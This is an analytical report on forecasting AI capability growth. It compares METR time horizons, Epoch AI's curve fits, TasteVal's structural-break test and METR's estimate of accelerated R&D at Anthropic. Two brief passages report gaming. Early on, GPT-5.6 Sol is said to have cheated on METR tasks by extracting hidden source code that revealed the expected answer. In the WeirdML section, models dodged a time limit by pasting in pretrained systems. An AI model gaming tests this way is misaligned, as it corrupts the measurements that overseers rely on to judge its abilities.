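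The two-part curve allows more growth. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when an exponential fitted to the same 15 models reaches a little under 5 hours. At that point, reasoning has about half its growth left and base abilities have very little, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 10 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is above this ceiling, but some of METR's corrections bring it below. For example, METR got between 5 and 6 hours when it used only private tasks and adjusted for errors in task lengths.

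The curves were due to separate in the summer of 2026, but results on the old tasks couldn't show which one fit better. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

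The November update provides a better test. The horizons below for Moss's trajectories are interpolations from the forecast dates, taking a month as 730 hours, since the forecasts match the horizons of late 2025 only on that reading:

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | about 3.5 |
| METR's exponential, fitted to the same 15 models from 2019 | about 8 |
| S-curves for base and reasoning | under 10 |
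| Moss's linear trajectory, fitted from 2023 | about 21 |
| Moss's power law | about 35 |
| Moss's quadratic | about 40 |
| Best public models, as measured on METR's new tasks | up to 27 |

The new tasks may give longer or shorter horizons than the old ones would. If the shift were 55% in either direction, as large as GPT-5's in January, the old tasks would have given between 17 and 42 hours. That range excludes both S-curves and includes Moss's three growing trajectories. The two-part curve would fit only if the new tasks inflated horizons almost threefold. Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons kept doubling on the new tasks, although a straight-line fit could hide a slowdown in the last few months.

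The saturating trajectory is harder to reject because its ceiling is on ability rather than hours, and Moss reported only that it almost never reaches a time horizon of one month.

The start date again made more difference than the shape. The two exponentials in the table differ by a factor of 2.6, mostly because one includes the slow years before 2023, while Moss's linear and quadratic trajectories differ by a factor of 1.9. Over longer forecasts, the shape matters more. By November 2027, the linear trajectory reaches about 145 hours and the quadratic about 730. The two would then be easy to tell apart in principle, but METR would need tasks that take people weeks.

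A forecast made without fitting a new curve did well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. Cotra extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours using the long-run doubling time, which gave slightly under 20 hours, and added some for a possible speed-up. After Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is much closer to the first forecast, which suggests that Cotra revised too far in response to one high measurement.

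### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon's growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR calls this a good argument. Past a certain length, longer tasks may stop being harder for AI, and the horizon would then grow hugely even if ability improved no faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between length and difficulty could flatten or steepen beyond the range of current tasks, and METR's data can't show which.

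No date can be derived from the argument alone, so its supporters also cite past trends. Doubling times shortened in both 2024 and 2025 by ryan_greenblatt's estimates, and Moss's power-law fit favours shrinking doubling times over growing ones. But a single speed-up in 2024 would explain both findings. If doubling times were shrinking steadily, METR's estimate of the rate should have risen during 2026, yet its November estimate was no faster than its January estimate for models since 2024. The two estimates use different tasks, so this is only weak evidence against continued acceleration. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data did not constrain that date.

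The *AI 2027* scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve that has already proved too steep. It reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. In August, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. METR's November figure, probably for Claude Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the forecast. These results rule out that particular curve, but they don't rule out a gentler acceleration or one that starts later.

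The AI Futures Project now expects a later start, because AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's work on Anthropic that AI is already making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. This feedback is a better reason to expect acceleration than a curve fitted to past horizons, since the curve contains almost no information about the feedback. However, the estimate for Anthropic is itself very uncertain.

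Faster growth on METR's tasks also might not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. These figures come from messier work, so they can't show which curve is right for METR's tasks, but they limit what we can infer about jobs from that curve.

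A simple calculation shows how much forecasts depend on the assumed acceleration. Suppose the next doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $q$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$d\,\frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

months, or $nd$ months if $q = 1$. From 27 hours, 13 doublings lead to about 220,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work. With $d$ at 3.6 months, that takes 3.9 years if the doubling time stays constant. It takes 2.2 years if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and 7.4 years if each is 10% slower. Differences of 10% between successive doublings are far too small to detect in METR's data. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a similar parameter, and METR warned in January 2026 that this parameter alone could move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

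## Epoch AI's test of eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes by how well each one forecast results that weren't used to fit it. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on three measures of progress, and a single straight line did best on the fourth. The test is good evidence that progress sped up on the first three measures, but weak evidence about the shape of the speed-up, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

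### The four measures

Two of the measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, taken from Time Horizon 1.1. Epoch AI added an older score for GPT-3.5 to the ECI, which extends that series back to March 2022.

Epoch AI built the other two for this test. Its Combined Math Index joins results on individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, with a difficulty and a slope for each question. The WeirdML V2 index covers 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Some of these can be partly solved by guessing, and on some even a perfect approach would fall short of 100%, so Epoch AI rescales each accuracy:

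$$\text{adjusted} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{raw} - \text{guessing}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{guessing}}\right)$$

In one task, models predict the results of chess games, and always answering that white wins gives about 50% accuracy. If the ceiling were 80%, a raw accuracy of 65% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

The four measures overlap. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, so agreement between it and the mathematics index is not independent confirmation.

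### The eight curves

In these formulas, $y$ is the score and $t$ is the number of years since the first model in the series:

| Curve | Formula | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | $a_1 + b_1 t$ for non-reasoning models, $a_2 + b_2 t$ for reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | $a + bt + c\max(0, t - \tau)$, or a single line if that has the lower BIC | May change once |
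| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Rises, faster for a larger $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

The hyperbola is the most extreme of the curves. With $b = 10$ and $t_0 = 5$, its last term is 2 at the start, 2.5 after one year, 5 after three, 10 after four and 20 after four and a half. It has no finite value at five years, so if METR's series followed this curve, the time horizon would become infinite on a definite date.

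Epoch AI restricted the last five curves to a steady or accelerating pace, so none of the candidates represented a gradual slowdown. When the single line performs best, progress did not visibly speed up, but it may have gradually slowed.

The log-augmented line also depends directly on the start date. Its slope rises by $0.69c$ each time $t$ doubles, so the slope rises as much between years one and two as between years two and four. Adding an older model moves $t = 0$ earlier, along with the period when the slope rises fastest. The other smooth curves mostly avoid this because they can shift along the time axis.

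### Four ways to prepare the data

Epoch AI fitted every curve to four versions of each series:

- **Record-setting releases** is the frontier series, in which a burst of records counts several times and a long gap counts for nothing.
- **Named releases** has the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaving out minor variants stops one company from filling a few months with near-copies of the same model.
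- **Daily maximum** is the running maximum, with one point for every day. Each month now has the same weight, however many models came out in it.
- **Daily interpolated** also has one point a day, but joins consecutive records with straight lines instead of keeping the score flat until the next one.

Interpolation corrects a bias in the daily maximum. The daily maximum stays flat between releases while the ability to build better models keeps growing, so it lags behind that ability. If companies start to release models more often, the lag shrinks and the daily maximum climbs faster, even when the underlying pace is the same.

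The invented five-point series, which runs for 36 months and doubles its pace at month 24, shows both effects. Suppose companies also release models at months 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35, each exactly on the existing path. A straight line fitted to each version gives these doubling times:

| Preparation | Five models (months) | With the five extra models (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting releases | 9.3 | 8.9 |
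| Daily maximum | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Daily interpolated | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The extra models add no new progress, but in the record-setting version they raise the last six months' share of the points from 40% to 70%, which pulls the line towards the recent pace. In the interpolated version, those months make up a sixth of the days with or without the extra models, and the result doesn't change.

Interpolation uses later releases to estimate earlier values. The interpolated ECI for September 2023, for example, depends on Claude 3 Opus, which came out the following February. An analyst who tests forecasts on such a series has to redo the interpolation at each cut-off to keep later results out of the training data. A thousand interpolated daily points also contain no more information than the few releases used to calculate them.

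### Ranking curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI scored the curves by *expanding-window cross-validation*. This method fits each curve to the results up to some date, forecasts all later results and records the errors, then adds the next result to the training data and repeats. The held-out points always come after the training data, as they would for a real forecaster, whereas cross-validation for a LOESS bandwidth usually holds out points in the middle of a series, with neighbours on both sides.

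Epoch AI scored the forecasts by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. It calculated this for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to focus on the six-month error, as a compromise between forecasting a meaningful distance ahead and the short history available. For the two versions based on releases, it averaged the errors both by release and by day, so that a month with many releases could not dominate the daily average.

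One step of this procedure, on the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, shows how it works. Suppose the training data end with GPT-5 in August 2025. Four models set records in the next six months: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. The table gives the RMSE for those four, first with a series that starts at GPT-4 and then with GPT-3.5 added, at 118.6 points from an older version of the index:

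| Curve | Start at GPT-4 (ECI points) | Start at GPT-3.5 (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning split | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Quadratic | 7.7 | 4.8 |

The quadratic does badly because it extends the jump to the first reasoning models into an ever-steeper climb. The single line does nearly as well as the split if the series starts at GPT-4, but its error more than doubles when GPT-3.5 is added. GPT-3.5 scored about 12 points above where the line through the later records would put a model in March 2022, so including it flattens the line and makes the forecasts too low. The split is unaffected because all four later records are reasoning models, and the older models don't affect their line. Epoch AI's ECI series included GPT-3.5, so its start date put the single line at a disadvantage, at least at this step.

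### How much the test can say about 2024

Epoch AI wanted at least four or five data points to fit each curve, so the first training window ends in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch AI's earlier search put the ECI's breakpoint in April 2024, two months before the first ECI forecast, so the ECI test can't show whether any curve would have predicted a bend at that date. Only METR's series has forecasts from before April 2024, and those rest on very few points. A power law has four parameters, so it can fit four or five points almost exactly and still forecast poorly.

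The reasoning split can't be tested early either, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 and fitting a line requires at least two records. With only the first two reasoning records, o1-mini and o1, the split already forecast the next three records better than a single line did, though not well. On the September 2026 scores, a line through o1-mini and o1 rises by 23 points a year and overshoots the next three records by 3 to 6 points, while a single line from GPT-4 to o1 undershoots them by 5 to 8.

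The split also benefits from hindsight. By April 2026, Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in the autumn of 2024 would have had to guess that this new feature, unlike many others, needed a separate line. Cross-validation guards against a curve with too many adjustable numbers, but it can't correct for choosing the curve after seeing the data. The ECI scores reflect hindsight too, because Epoch AI fits all models together, so a benchmark result from 2026 can change a score from 2024.

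The number of forecasts also overstates the amount of independent test data. Only three six-month windows fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping. Most of the errors in the average come from the same few releases, forecast from slightly different cut-off dates.

### A check on the ranking

Epoch AI used a leave-one-out test to check whether the best-ranked curve depended on a few results. It first ranked the curves by average six-month error for each combination of measure, data preparation and way of averaging the errors, which gave 24 rankings. It then repeated the rankings, leaving out one release at a time. For the daily versions, it left out a continuous tenth of the data instead, because removing one day from a thousand would have almost no effect.

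Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. With fewer than 20 releases, a single trial is more than 5% of the total, so one influential model can be enough to add a second curve. This low threshold suits the set's purpose of showing which curves come close. Epoch AI describes the method as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It can't detect an error that several models share, such as a mistake in how the index links old benchmarks to new ones.

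### Three measures with a speed-up

The reasoning split was the best curve overall on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On METR's logarithmic scale, a slope two to three times as steep means a doubling time one-half to one-third as long. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, so bursts of releases probably do not explain the speed-up.

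On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. As in Moss's comparison, the curves are similar over the recent past and differ mainly in their forecasts.

The evidence is clearer that progress sped up than by how much. In Epoch AI's September analysis, reasoning models improved 2.2 times as fast as non-reasoning models on the ECI, but only 1.3 times as fast when GPT-4 is excluded. Starting earlier, by adding GPT-3.5, makes less difference. It lowers the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 5.9 points a year, which raises the ratio to 2.4.

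The name of the split may also suggest too simple a cause. Over the same few months, companies began to use more computing power when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning in training. Epoch AI notes that these changes were related but not identical, so the split is imperfect. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The result also assumes that points are equally hard to gain anywhere on each scale.

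### The exception, WeirdML

On WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration. According to *WeirdML*, the benchmark's page, a model writes code to train a small machine-learning system on unfamiliar data. It gets five submissions, with the accuracy reported after each one, and the best result counts. The code must finish within 120 seconds on one graphics processor.

Epoch AI suggests that these restrictions explain the result. Recent training has focused on models that use tools and work through long tasks, and WeirdML allows neither. A later experiment, *Agentic WeirdML*, partly supports this. Two models could explore the data, use a graphics processor and test code before submitting it, with up to 20 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task:

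| Model | Regular WeirdML | With agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% |

The restrictions clearly held Claude Opus 4.7 back, but GPT-5.5 gained much less. Some of the gain may also come from avoiding the 120-second limit on training. In half of the runs, both models sometimes did this by training a system in advance and pasting it into their submission. The restrictions could explain the missing speed-up only if they held new models back more than old ones, and nobody ran the old models with the same tools.

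A simpler explanation is that the WeirdML series is too short. It leaves out models from before mid-2023, mainly because they could not take in enough text at once to do the tasks, so it covers only about a year before the first reasoning models. The first forecast comes in January 2025, after the change the test was meant to detect. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the test had little statistical power on WeirdML. The result is a reason to doubt that the speed-up was universal, but it is weak evidence that progress on this kind of task stayed steady.

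### Claude Fable 5.2 and the reasoning trend

New ECI scores have since provided another test of the curves. In early October 2026, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the index's upward trend "continues unabated". Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautioned that it was "just one data point".

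The reasoning line that Epoch AI fitted in September reaches 167.9 on Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the top of the interval. In late August, the best score was 2.5 points below the line. Anyone judging the current pace from the latest record would have seen a slowdown in August and a surge in November.

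A straight line to Claude Fable 5.2 rises by more than 25 points a year if it starts at Fable 5 in June, and by 17 if it starts at o1-mini. Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 reasoning records in the September fit raises the slope from 14.2 points a year to 15.6.

The same release can serve as one more round of cross-validation. These are the forecasts for 9 November from three of Epoch AI's curve shapes, fitted to the September scores for records up to June 2026:

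| Curve | Start at GPT-4 | Start at GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 166.8 | 164.1 |
| Reasoning split | 167.9 | 167.9 |
| Quadratic | 173.5 | 173.0 |

The quadratic came within a point this time, but in the forecasts from August 2025 it had missed by far more than the split. The closer result is consistent with a pace that is still increasing, but a single unusually strong model could also have produced it. The quadratic's forecast had also reached 169 by late August, when the best actual score was still 162.5.

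The scores are not settled enough to decide between these curves. Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method after fitting the September line. Bogaart and colleagues put the average change at about one point for models stronger than GPT-4, but GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 when Lee analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in November.

The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement value affects the results. The effect is probably largest for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. If Fable 5.2's score turned out to be three points too high, the reasoning split and the quadratic would miss the corrected score by about the same amount, in opposite directions.

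## A search for a break in scores for research taste

A newer and narrower measure, of how well AI models choose research experiments, shows a much larger change of pace. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated that this skill had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. They tried many dates for the change and corrected their statistical test for having tried many. The speed-up is too large to dismiss as noise, but its size depends heavily on how they score the models.

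### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but doesn't write the experiment code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on one graphics processor, with up to 40 hours of processor time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

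A model's *compute multiplier* compares how much processor time the expert and the model need for the same result:

$$M = \frac{h_{\text{expert}}(s)}{h_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores. For the run with the higher final score, $h$ is the time it took to reach $s$. For the other run, $h$ is the full 40 hours. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after 4 hours, the multiplier is 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn take geometric means, first over six runs of each task and then over the tasks.

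The formula works poorly when the two runs are far apart, because every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to human units.

They tested 20 models and fitted trends to 17, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They left out Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 because these were not frontier models when they came out. The 17 include some models that scored below earlier ones, so they are not strictly a frontier series, but keeping those models avoids favouring lucky measurements.

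### Finding the break

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold in a little over three years, doubling every six months on average. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits this rise poorly, because models in the middle of the period fall below the line and those at both ends lie above it. Growth that was slow at first and fast later would produce this pattern.

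Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a break at each release date that left at least three models on each side, about a dozen dates in all. For each date $\tau$, they fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and calculated the *Chow F-statistic*. In the version in Hansen (2012), *Structural Breaks*, applied to two straight lines, it is

$$F(\tau) = \frac{[\text{RSS}_1 - \text{RSS}_2(\tau)]\,/\,2}{\text{RSS}_2(\tau)\,/\,(n-4)}$$

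$\text{RSS}_1$ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and $\text{RSS}_2(\tau)$ is the total for the two lines. The second line adds two parameters, making four, so with 17 models $n-4$ is 13. A large $F$ means that splitting the data improves the fit by more than two extra parameters normally would.

The largest value, 26.5, comes at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It implies that the two lines reduce the squared error by about 80%. The doubling time is 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). The acceleration factor is therefore 4.7, compared with 1.85 for the ECI in 2024.

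These lines don't have to meet, unlike the joined lines in Epoch AI's search. The later line is an ordinary fit with a start date of 11 December 2025, so the older models affect the recent rate only through the choice of that date. When Jaffe and Sherburn required the lines to meet, the later doubling time was slightly shorter, so the speed-up doesn't depend on allowing a jump between them.

The rate before the break also depends less on the first model than it did for the ECI. GPT-4 has a leverage of about 0.7 among the six models before the break, but leaving it out only lengthens the doubling time for that period to about 17 months on the published scores.

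The changing mix of companies in the data doesn't explain the break either. Five of the six earlier models are from OpenAI, while six of the eleven later ones are from Anthropic. But the scores of OpenAI's models alone rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 1.60 for GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every four months.

### Correcting for the search

The ordinary table of F values applies only if the analyst chose the break date before looking at the scores. Even if the pace never changed, some dates will split the data better than others by chance, and the search picks the best one. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that standard theory fails here because a break date has no meaning if there is no break. The largest statistic therefore follows a different distribution from the statistic at one fixed date.

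Searching for the break date roughly doubles the $F$ statistic needed for significance. In the updated table from Andrews (2003), the 5% threshold for two parameters in a large sample is equivalent to an $F$ of 3.0 for a fixed date and 5.9 for a search that excludes the first and last 15% of the data.

Even that table can be misleading when there are few data points. In an example from Hansen, a test for a break in US economic growth gave a p-value of 0.008 using the table but 0.106 using simulations based on the data. The table also assumes that the horizontal variable has no trend, but release dates do have one.

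Jaffe and Sherburn handled both problems by simulation. They made 3,000 artificial series with no break by shuffling the single line's residuals, and repeated the whole search on each one. The corrected p-value is the share of these series with a maximum $F$ at least as large as the real one. They applied this to the compute multiplier and to a *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores and ignores how long the model took to reach them:

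| Series | Largest F | p-value if the date had been fixed in advance | p-value corrected for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, by release date | 26.5 | 0.00003 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier, by ECI score | 14.5 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier, by release date | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

The correction changes the verdict on the performance multiplier, which would have looked like a clear break without it. The compute multiplier passes easily.

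The correction still assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others'. Successive versions of Claude Opus may well fall on the same side of the line, which can look like a change of pace. This probably makes the corrected p-values somewhat too small, though an $F$ of 26.5 is well above the threshold for significance.

A significant result also doesn't show that the change was sudden, because a gradual acceleration would produce the same pattern of residuals. The evidence against a constant pace is therefore stronger than the evidence for a turning point in December 2025.

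### Two ways to score the same runs

The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. Some of the published scores show how differently the two measures behave:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
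| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From o1 to o3, the final results nearly doubled, but the compute multiplier barely changed. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the final results improved by only 63%, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold.

Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 70% of the final score after 10 hours, 90% after 20 and 100% after 40. Models that finish at those three levels have compute multipliers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each step doubles the multiplier, although the second step adds half as much to the score as the first. Steady progress in final scores could therefore appear as accelerating progress in compute multipliers.

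The compute multiplier is still more useful for estimating how much processor time a better researcher saves. But its break doesn't necessarily mean that companies began improving their models faster in December 2025. The performance multiplier doesn't rule that out either, because its largest $F$ falls on the same date and a test on 17 models can easily miss a moderate change.

### Choosing the break again in each resample

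To compute their intervals, Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,000 new data sets by resampling the tasks and then the runs within each task, and they repeated the search for a break in each one. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of draws and at GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. When they fixed the date of the break instead of searching for it, the interval for the recent doubling time narrowed from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months.

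If $b$ is the later slope and $\tau$ the chosen break, the variance of the slope has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(b) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(b \mid \tau)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[b \mid \tau])$$

The first part is the variation in the slope for a given break date. The second is the variation in the average slope across break dates, and fixing the date removes it.

Most of the extra width is at the fast end, apparently because some of the alternative dates start the line at a lower score. A line from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 has a doubling time of about three months. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2, so the doubling time is just over two months for a line from Claude Opus 4.5 and just under two months for one from GPT-5.4.

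*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews results showing that, in a very large sample, the estimated slopes behave as if the break date were known. But *Pre and post break parameter inference* (Elliott and Müller, 2014) shows that treating the estimated date as true gives misleading intervals unless the break is large. The estimated date here changes in half of the draws, so the wider interval is the better one to use.

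Repeating the search doesn't remove every bias. Choosing the date that best separates two lines tends to exaggerate the difference between them. The median draw had a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than the published 3.0, which is the direction this bias would push it. Every draw also contains the same models, as in METR's bootstrap.

### ECI score in place of release date

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search with each model's ECI score on the horizontal axis instead of its release date. The slope then measures how much research taste improves per point of general capability. According to Epoch AI, the index covers 59 benchmarks, including tests of chess puzzles, mathematics and software engineering.

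A break in taste scores by date but not by ECI score would mean that taste sped up in step with general capability. If the break appeared only by ECI score, general progress would have changed pace while taste had not. For example, if ECI scores began rising more slowly while taste kept improving at the old rate, each ECI point would come with a larger gain in taste.

The trend in the compute multiplier breaks at GPT-5.2, whether measured against ECI score or time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). Its growth per ECI point was 3.4 times as fast after the break, and its growth per month was 4.7 times as fast. The ratio of these two figures suggests that the models' ECI scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast after the break, so faster general progress explains a small part of the monthly speed-up.

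The two breaks are not independent evidence, because both fits use the same compute multipliers. If diminishing returns bend that scale upwards, both fits will show the bend. Uneven ECI points could also contribute, because if points above 153 were harder to gain, each would seem to bring more taste. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, twenty months before the break in TasteVal. But the two dates don't conflict, because TasteVal's search could not have found a break in 2024. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 came out before 2025, so the earliest date with three models before it is o3's release in April 2025.

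Under one set of parameters, the AI Futures Project's model assumed about 8 ECI points per doubling of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted the post-break rate of 4.6, which moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They described this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Their interval for the rate includes 8, so the data don't rule out the slower assumption.

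### Three models at the recent end

A three-model minimum allows the search to include very recent dates, but three models are too few for a reliable rate. The published scores typically differ from the two-line fit by about 0.4 doublings, or a third. If three models came out a month apart, the standard error of their slope would be 0.3 doublings a month. If the true doubling time were three months, an error of that size would give an estimate of 1.6 months or about 30, depending on its direction.

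Eleven models follow the December break, counting GPT-5.2, so it doesn't rest on such a short segment. It also doesn't depend entirely on the last few models. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest, the median doubling time was 3.0 months and the break remained significant in 82% of draws, compared with at least 91% in their other checks.

The minimum matters more for a change in the autumn of 2026. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the data, or about three models here, because breaks closer to the ends give misleading results. Even within the allowed range, the test has little power near the end.

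*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) presents a test for a change followed by as few as one observation. As Hansen describes it, the test compares the errors in the last few points with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. With 17 models, the last three can be compared with only 12 earlier stretches. Even if the latest errors were larger than those in all 12, a result that extreme would occur by chance at least once in about 13 tries.

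## METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up

Public trend lines end with the latest release, but AI companies have newer models they haven't released. METR obtained scores for some of Anthropic's unreleased models, and in November 2026 it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The evidence for some speed-up is fairly strong, since every alternative analysis METR reported also found one. The factor of two is much less certain because it depends on a slow earlier period, on assumptions in the scoring, and on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

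### The estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks' work with Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

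The main measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. The AECI rose by 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025 and by 29 points a year after that, according to a Korean summary by 9bow (2026), *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*. The acceleration factor, which is the later rate divided by the earlier one, is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

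Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. They said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so their estimate is more than a rounded version of the AECI result.

Unreleased models have no release date, so they have to be plotted by another date. METR's data include the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The choice between this date and the release date affects the slope only if the delay between them changes. If the delay grew from one month to three over a year, twelve months of internal progress would be spread over fourteen months of public releases, and progress would look 14% slower by release date.

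### Statistical error and choices of method

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scores. Brinsa reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This choice affected the result most. More test results would narrow the statistical interval, but they would narrow the range across assumptions only if they showed that some assumptions fit badly.

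The difficulty assumption matters because a benchmark score is roughly the share of tasks that are easy enough for the model. To go from 90% to 95%, a model has to master another 5% of the tasks, and the extra capability this takes depends on how far apart in difficulty those tasks are. The table compares that gain with the gain needed to go from 50% to 55%, under three textbook distributions of difficulty:

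| Assumed distribution of difficulty | Capability gain from 90% to 95%, if the gain from 50% to 55% counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, with few extremely hard tasks | 2.9 |
| Logistic distribution, the ECI's standard S-curve | 3.7 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, with more extremely hard tasks | 5.2 |

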